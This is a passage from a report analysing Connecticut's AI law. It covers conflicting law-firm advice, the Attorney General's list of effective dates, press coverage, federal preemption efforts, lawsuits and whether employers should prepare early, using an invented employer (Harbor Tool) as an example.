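The firms that recommended these steps also sell help with them. Nixon Peabody offered to help businesses "build a roadmap" before the October 2026 and October 2027 dates. Fisher Phillips told employers to work with one of its attorneys to get bias-test results. Faegre Drinker labels its website as attorney advertising.

This gives firms a reason to stress urgency, but it doesn't make their advice wrong, and a lawyer who works with the act is often the best person to ask. Ogletree Deakins wrote of a "short runway", and Epstein Becker Green's *Frances Green Authors Article in Databird Business Journal* said the law's "clock is already running". Both Epstein Becker Green and Fisher Phillips listed the rules dividing duties between employers and vendors among the changes for October 2026, although those rules apply only to tools in use from October 2027.

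Other firms with the same incentive gave milder advice. Djuric of DLA Piper wrote that employers "may wish to review existing practices" and prepare for the 2027 duties.

Agreement between the alerts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because one of them was published twice. The Robinson+Cole article first ran in the Hartford Business Journal, and CBIA then reposted it.

### Governance programs and risk assessments

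Lawyers disagreed most sharply over how much a company must do internally. Faegre Drinker wrote on June 1 that companies must implement "governance programs, risk assessments, and clear disclosures". A day later, Marmor and colleagues at Holland & Knight wrote that the employment rules require neither risk assessments nor internal governance.

The Connecticut General Assembly's final text supports Holland & Knight's reading. Sections 7 to 12 require employers and vendors to share information, but none of them mentions a governance program or a risk assessment, or requires a person to review the tool's decisions. The Future of Privacy Forum summarized the employment rules as "a heads-up, not an audit or assessment". Kilpatrick's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation*, dated June 29, contrasted the act's targeted approach with broader governance laws.

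Other parts of the act do require some internal processes:

- Large frontier developers need an anonymous reporting channel, with quarterly reports to directors.
- Companion operators need a crisis protocol and, if they serve minors, safeguards against harmful conversations.
- State agencies must assess an AI product's impact before they deploy it.

Faegre Drinker's statement is therefore partly right for a few kinds of organization, but wrong for companies in general. Fernhill needs none of these processes.

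The firm also described legal protections that the act does not contain. One was a presumption that a company used reasonable care if it complied with the act. Another was a defense for a company that found a violation by testing its own system for faults, fixed it within 60 days and followed a recognized standard. Faegre Drinker named the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 would not give a company this defense in Connecticut, though the company might have good business reasons to pay for it.

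These mistakes probably came from an older text rather than a wish to sell more work, since an invented defense makes the law look less threatening. The alert also refers to "integrators" and "algorithmic discrimination", which the act does not regulate under those names. According to Jones, lawmakers had twice failed to pass an earlier AI bill. The alert may include details from one of those bills.

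Holland & Knight was right about governance but also relied partly on an earlier version of the bill. Its lawyers described a voluntary safe harbor program, under which an approved company would be presumed to comply with consumer protection and privacy laws. The Senate had already removed that program from the bill, so no company could apply.

The nearest thing in the final act is a pilot program under section 33, which takes effect on July 1, 2027. The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five independent organizations to check AI models against standards for preventing harm. A company whose model passes can use the result as evidence if a private party sues it over an injury or property damage within the scope of the check. The company can't use the result against the Attorney General, who enforces most of the act.

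Modest governance may still be worthwhile. Brody and Chiota wrote in *Connecticut Regulates AI in Employment Decision Making* that even responsible companies may need formal review procedures and documents explaining how people consider automated outputs. The 2027 hiring notice must explain how a tool's data counts toward a decision, so an employer will need to know this anyway. Michael Goldfarb, the employment lawyer Giella interviewed, called "a human eye" crucial, especially when an employer is firing someone. Fernhill could adopt human review to avoid bad decisions, but it should not record it as a requirement of the act.

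Burns and Pitcher made a different kind of mistake by taking their definition of generative AI from the wrong section. They used the one in section 24, on a state technology fund, which covers any AI that can produce synthetic digital content, including text. The media rules have their own definition, which covers images, audio and video. The maker of a text-only chatbot who followed the alert could have spent the summer looking for a way to mark text that the media rules don't cover.

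### The Attorney General's September list

On September 16, the Connecticut Attorney General told consumers they would have new rights under AI and privacy laws "beginning October 1, 2026". The notice listed seven requirements under the CART Act, five on chatbots and children and two on employment. Only one of the seven, on discrimination, was in force on October 1.

| Requirement on the Attorney General's list | When it begins |
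|---|---|
| Protocol for chats that indicate a risk of self-harm | January 1, 2027 |
| Parental controls | January 1, 2027 |
| No harmful communications to children | January 1, 2027 |
| No encouragement of violence, substance abuse or disordered eating | January 1, 2027 |
| No romantic interactions or manipulative techniques | January 1, 2027 |
| Written notice from employers that use AI in decisions | October 1, 2027 |
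| No discrimination through AI | October 1, 2026; older law already banned discrimination |

The list gave no separate dates for these requirements, although the same notice gave January 1, 2027, as the deadline for data brokers to register under the state's new privacy law. The list also left out four changes that did begin on October 1: the layoff disclosure, the subscription notice, the marking of AI-made media and whistleblower protections at frontier developers.

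The opening sentence would lead most people to think that every item on the list took effect on October 1. The Attorney General's office could reply that it was describing what the act contains and did not mean that every item began at once, which is a fair reading of the list alone.

A press notice cannot change the date in a statute. If a parent had complained in October 2026 that a companion app lacked parental controls, the Attorney General could not have enforced section 6 against the operator until January 2027.

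The notice could have caused some unnecessary work for Fernhill. The list referred to "chatbots" without mentioning the exclusion for customer service, so the retailer might have looked for parental controls for its delivery-tracking chatbot. It might also have written a hiring notice a year early. An employer planning a layoff faced a greater risk, because it could have read the whole list without learning about the one disclosure it owed.

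The list may be a better guide to the priorities of Attorney General William Tong. He emphasized protecting children from dangerous chatbots, which suggests that his office will turn its attention to operators of AI companions soon after their duties begin.

### How the press reported the date

News coverage in the following two weeks often treated October 1 as the start of the whole law. The day after the notice, Roman (2026) published an article headlined *New CT laws on data privacy and AI take effect next month*. *Nearly 100 Connecticut Laws Take Effect October 1*, from the Danbury radio station 98Q, included disclosure rules for employers that screen applicants with AI among the new laws, although those rules do not apply until October 2027.

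The summary in *New CT AI, data privacy laws go into effect Oct. 1* (Lockhart, 2026) included minors' use of social media among the subjects the new laws address. The act's rules on that subject begin in January 2028, so someone who read only the headline and summary could have expected those rules more than a year too early.

Sharp (2026) wrote more carefully in *CT laws effective Oct. 1* that nearly 100 state laws would "fully or partially take effect". One of the clearest headlines appeared in South Korea, where 송 (2026) reported in *코네티컷 AI법 10월 시행…해고 때 AI 관련성 공개 의무, 챗봇 규제는 2027년부터* that the layoff disclosure requirement had begun and the chatbot rules would follow in 2027.

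Some trade guidance was also easy to misread. CHRO Association's *Connecticut's New AI Law Puts Employers on Notice* gave October 1, 2026, as the effective date and mentioned "further obligations" in 2027. An employer could conclude that the hiring disclosures were due in 2026 and other duties in 2027. The Robinson+Cole article also opened with October 1, 2026, but later gave October 1, 2027, as the date for the disclosures.

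### What companies did

There is little public evidence of what companies did before October 1. Jones's article on preparation quotes lawyers on what they were telling clients, and it appeared four months before the deadline. The alerts also show only what law firms recommended, not whether clients followed the advice.

The October layoffs at Cannondale and S&S Worldwide are the closest thing to evidence from named employers, but they came after the rule took effect. News reports don't show whether either company had changed its procedure over the summer.

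Several of the October duties leave few public traces, so companies may have prepared even though there is little public evidence of it. A frontier developer can post its whistleblower notice on an office wall or send it to staff. A subscription seller shows its notice to customers at checkout. An employer that tests its hiring software has good reasons to keep the results private, especially if its lawyer ordered the test.

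Media marking is easier to check, because anyone can create an image with a popular generator, download it and look for a record of its origin. But finding a record would not show that the company acted because of Connecticut, since OpenAI and Adobe were already attaching C2PA records, the kind the act names, to generated images in 2024. It would be stronger evidence if a company began marking audio or video in the summer of 2026, or mentioned Connecticut when it announced the change.

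Some later duties will produce clearer evidence. From January 1, 2027, operators of AI companions must publish their crisis protocols, and from October 2027, job applicants will receive notices that name the tool. State agencies must already post an impact assessment at least 60 days before they deploy a new AI product.

A survey could fill part of the gap if it asked about specific duties. Fernhill could truthfully say it was "ready for Connecticut's AI law" on October 1 after doing almost nothing, because little was due by then. It could also say it was not ready, because it had not drafted its 2027 hiring notice. A more specific survey would ask employers whether they had filed a federal layoff notice since October 1 and how they had answered the AI question, and would ask makers of image generators which file types they mark.

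## Whether to prepare for the later duties now or wait

In the autumn of 2026, businesses still had three large sets of duties ahead of them: rules on companion chatbots from January 1, 2027, hiring notices from October 1, 2027, and rules for social platforms from January 1, 2028. Businesses that prepared early risked paying for work that a new law might make useless, but waiting might leave them too little time to comply.

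Companion chatbot operators had little to gain by waiting, because the legislature's 2027 session opens on January 6, five days after their duties begin. Employers and social platforms could reasonably either prepare or wait, because the session must end by June 9, almost four months before the hiring duties start.

### Rules that lawmakers have already replaced

Connecticut's HB 5222 had already exempted small sellers of AI subscriptions from a notice requirement before that requirement took effect. Small sellers that had not prepared for it were no worse off.

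Colorado is a closer parallel for employers. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department had sued over the 2024 law, but no court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". An employer that had paid for tests only to satisfy the 2024 law may no longer have needed them.

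Connecticut's hiring rules are also unclear in places. Proskauer told employers to watch for guidance on when a tool "meaningfully alters" a decision. The legislature could also clarify whether employers must send notices about tools they installed before October 2027. Either clarification would affect how many notices an employer has to send, so notices finished in 2026 might need rewriting.

### What the working group could propose

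Section 18 of the act set up a working group that must report to a legislative committee by February 1, 2027. Of its 16 voting seats, eight are for representatives of the AI industry, businesses that use AI, or small businesses, and two are for labor organizations. An employer might see this makeup as a reason to hope for lighter rules.

But the group's main task is to propose more legislation. It must draft bills to regulate general-purpose AI models and to make social media platforms signal when they show AI-made content. It must also recommend who should be liable when an AI agent acts for a small business. The act doesn't require the group to review the hiring rules, though a broader instruction to propose AI legislation would allow it to.

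The report cannot change any duty unless the legislature passes a bill, and that bill could add duties as easily as remove them. The working group therefore gives businesses good reason to delay the final wording of a notice, but not to assume that they won't need one.

### Why an executive order doesn't repeal the act

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the US attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also bars states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some of the funding from a federal broadband grant program.

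An executive order directs the federal government and does not by itself repeal a state statute. Congress can override a state law by passing a statute, and a federal agency can do so by issuing a binding rule under powers that Congress gave it. A court can also block a state law that violates the US Constitution. The threat to broadband money might persuade Connecticut to amend the act, but until it does, an employer can't ignore a duty because of the order.

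The administration's other steps haven't changed state law either. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard." On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a proposed policy statement saying that federal law overrides a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. A policy statement gives an agency's view of the law, which a court can reject.

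Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the law that the federal proposal singled out. That law banned "algorithmic discrimination". The hiring part of Connecticut's law contains no such ban and mostly requires notices, so the proposal's main example fits it poorly.

ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI.

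### What the bills in Congress would leave in place

Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI law by December 2, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan.

The bipartisan House draft bill from June proposed overriding some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Even that draft gave employers little reason to wait, because notifying job applicants isn't developing a model.

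According to Broadband Breakfast, H.R. 9925 would bar new state obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. It would preserve state rules for companies that deploy AI, protections for minors, state procurement rules and laws that apply generally. The table shows how those terms would apply to the Connecticut act.

| Part of the Connecticut act | Likely effect of H.R. 9925 |
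|---|---|
| Employers' hiring notices | None, because employers deploy the tools |
| Information that vendors owe employers | Probably none, because it explains how a tool uses personal data and is not a report on risks |
| Whistleblower rules for frontier developers | Uncertain; a developer could call the anonymous channel a form of incident reporting |
| Companion and social platform rules for minors | Probably none |
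| Limits on state agencies' purchases of AI | Probably none |

On November 19, Trahan called for the bill to set a minimum standard, so that more protective state laws would survive. That would also make the whistleblower rules more likely to survive, although someone would have to decide which law was more protective.

A Senate draft could pose a greater threat. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would override state AI laws while giving AI companies a duty of care. If the final text covered employers' use of AI, it could displace the hiring notice requirement. But the House will have a Democratic majority from January, and the leading House bill is moving toward protecting stronger state rules. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thought the midterm elections could lead to a federal standard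 but would not end the patchwork of state laws.

Technology companies still have a serious argument for one national rule. At the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said differing state laws are especially costly for smaller businesses. He also objected to laws that require age checks but restrict the information companies can keep from them. Section 39 of the Connecticut act does both, since a platform that has tried to determine a user's age must immediately delete the information it collected to do so. The platform could struggle to prove its check was reasonable. It could probably keep a record of its method and the result, but an amendment saying so would help.

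### The October lawsuit and other court cases

Spokeo and other people-search companies sued Connecticut's attorney general over a law that lets consumers delete online profiles containing their personal information, according to Law360's *Spokeo Says Conn. Privacy Law Targets Protected Speech*. The headline of CT Mirror's October 2 news roundup, *Data privacy lawsuit, subsidies for childcare staff* (2026), probably referred to this case and not to a challenge to the act, whose first duties had begun the day before.

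The CART Act contains no deletion right, so the companies are very likely challenging SB 4, the privacy law that the governor signed on the same day. PYMNTS's *Connecticut vs. California's Data Broker Laws* (2026) also places Connecticut's new duties for data brokers, which trade in personal information, in the state's consumer privacy law. A victory for Spokeo on the deletion right would not remove any duty under the CART Act.

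The Justice Department's known cases concern other states. It sued over Colorado's old law. It also backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI "nudify" tools, which create fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In August, a federal judge was considering whether to block that ban. NetChoice, which has challenged several states' social media rules for minors, listed no case against Connecticut in mid-November.

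Someone could still sue over the CART Act, but filing a suit would not suspend it. A court would have to block the relevant rule, and its order might protect only the companies that sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the US Supreme Court sharply limited federal judges' power to protect people who are not part of a case. An employer waiting for someone else to sue and win might therefore still have to comply after that win.

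### What an employer loses by waiting

Vendor contracts are the best reason to start early. Suppose Harbor Tool, the invented manufacturer that ranks applicants with RankWell, signs a three-year contract with RankWell's maker in February 2027. The contract will last until well after the hiring notices begin. If it doesn't require the maker to explain how RankWell uses personal data, Harbor Tool will have to ask for that later, when it has less bargaining power.

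The act already requires many vendors to provide this information, but only the Attorney General can enforce that duty. A contract would let Harbor Tool enforce it too. The clause should cover whatever information Connecticut law requires an employer to disclose, not copy the act's current list, so it still works if lawmakers change the list. Davis Polk advised companies to agree with their vendors on each side's role before October 1, 2027.

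Finding the tools also takes time. Proskauer advised employers to investigate how staff actually use each product, because a product's effect on decisions matters more than its label. A list of software purchases would show that Harbor Tool pays for RankWell, but not that one recruiter reads every application while another stops at the top 20. Harbor Tool would have to interview its recruiters to learn that, and might then have to change how they work.

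Employers have even less reason to delay testing for bias, because applicants can already bring discrimination claims. An employer that waits until October 2027 will have made a year of hiring decisions without test results to offer as evidence. It will also have only three months in which a violation of the notice rules could qualify for the cure period.

### How far one program could serve Connecticut and Colorado

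Colorado's replacement law, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, also requires employers to tell people about automated tools. Davis Polk compared the employment rules in the two states.

| | Connecticut | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Employers that deploy a covered tool in the state, and the tool's developers | Users of automated technology for "consequential decisions", including those about employment |
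| Decisions covered | Hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal, renewal, training and terms of employment | All "consequential decisions" related to employment |
| When someone interacts with a tool | Disclosure, unless it is obvious | Notice |
| Before a decision | Written notice with the tool's name, purpose, data and sources | No matching written notice in the comparison |
| After an unfavorable decision | Nothing further | Explanation of the tool's role within 30 days |

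Davis Polk says Connecticut's law covers more employment decisions than Colorado's, while Proskauer says it is less broad. The two firms may be comparing different things. Connecticut expressly includes discipline and selection for training, and an employer in Colorado might argue that a written warning or a place on a course isn't "consequential". But the hiring part of Connecticut's law covers only employment, whereas Colorado's key term isn't limited to employment.

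Suppose Harbor Tool opens a factory in Pueblo, Colorado, and uses RankWell there too. It could use the same inventory, vendor documents and description of the ranker in both states, as well as the same one-sentence notice telling people that they are interacting with an automated tool.

It would still need two procedures for rejected applicants. In New Haven, it would have to send the written notice before RankWell affected the decision, and could then reject the applicant without explaining the score. In Pueblo, if it rejected someone on March 1, it would have to explain RankWell's role by March 31. To do that, it would have to record how the score affected each person, which Connecticut's notice does not require.

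Harbor Tool could send the Colorado explanation to everyone, but Connecticut applicants would then receive more than their state's law requires. It would also have to look up Colorado's start date and exemptions in the Colorado statute, because Davis Polk's tables don't include them.

California's privacy regulations require employers to give notice before they use a tool. The notice must describe the tool's logic, its intended output and people's right to opt out. The description of the logic would help with Connecticut's notice, but Connecticut gives applicants no right to opt out, so copying the whole California notice would mislead them.

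### Work that keeps its value if the law changes

Some preparation would remain useful even if Connecticut rewrote its hiring rules or a federal law displaced them.

| Preparation | If Connecticut changes the notice rules | If the notice rules disappear |
|---|---|---|
| List of tools and how staff use them | Identifies the tools that the new rules cover | Helps with discrimination claims and other states' laws |
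| Vendor clause tied to current legal requirements | Covers the new requirements | Loses most of its use in Connecticut |
| Bias testing | Keeps its value | Keeps its value while discrimination law applies |
| Records of how scores affect decisions | Help with new notices | Help in Colorado and in discrimination cases |
| Final notice text and application screens | May need rewriting | Lose their use in Connecticut |

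An employer can therefore start on the inventory, contracts and testing now, and wait to finish the notice until the legislature adjourns in June 2027. An earlier rough draft would still help by showing which facts the vendor hasn't supplied. An employer whose tool requires major changes to its application pages may have to start before June, since a software supplier could need more than four months.

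Social platforms can similarly leave the health warning until last, because it has no use if a court blocks the rule. They need to prepare now to record minors' daily use, because the first annual report covers 2027.
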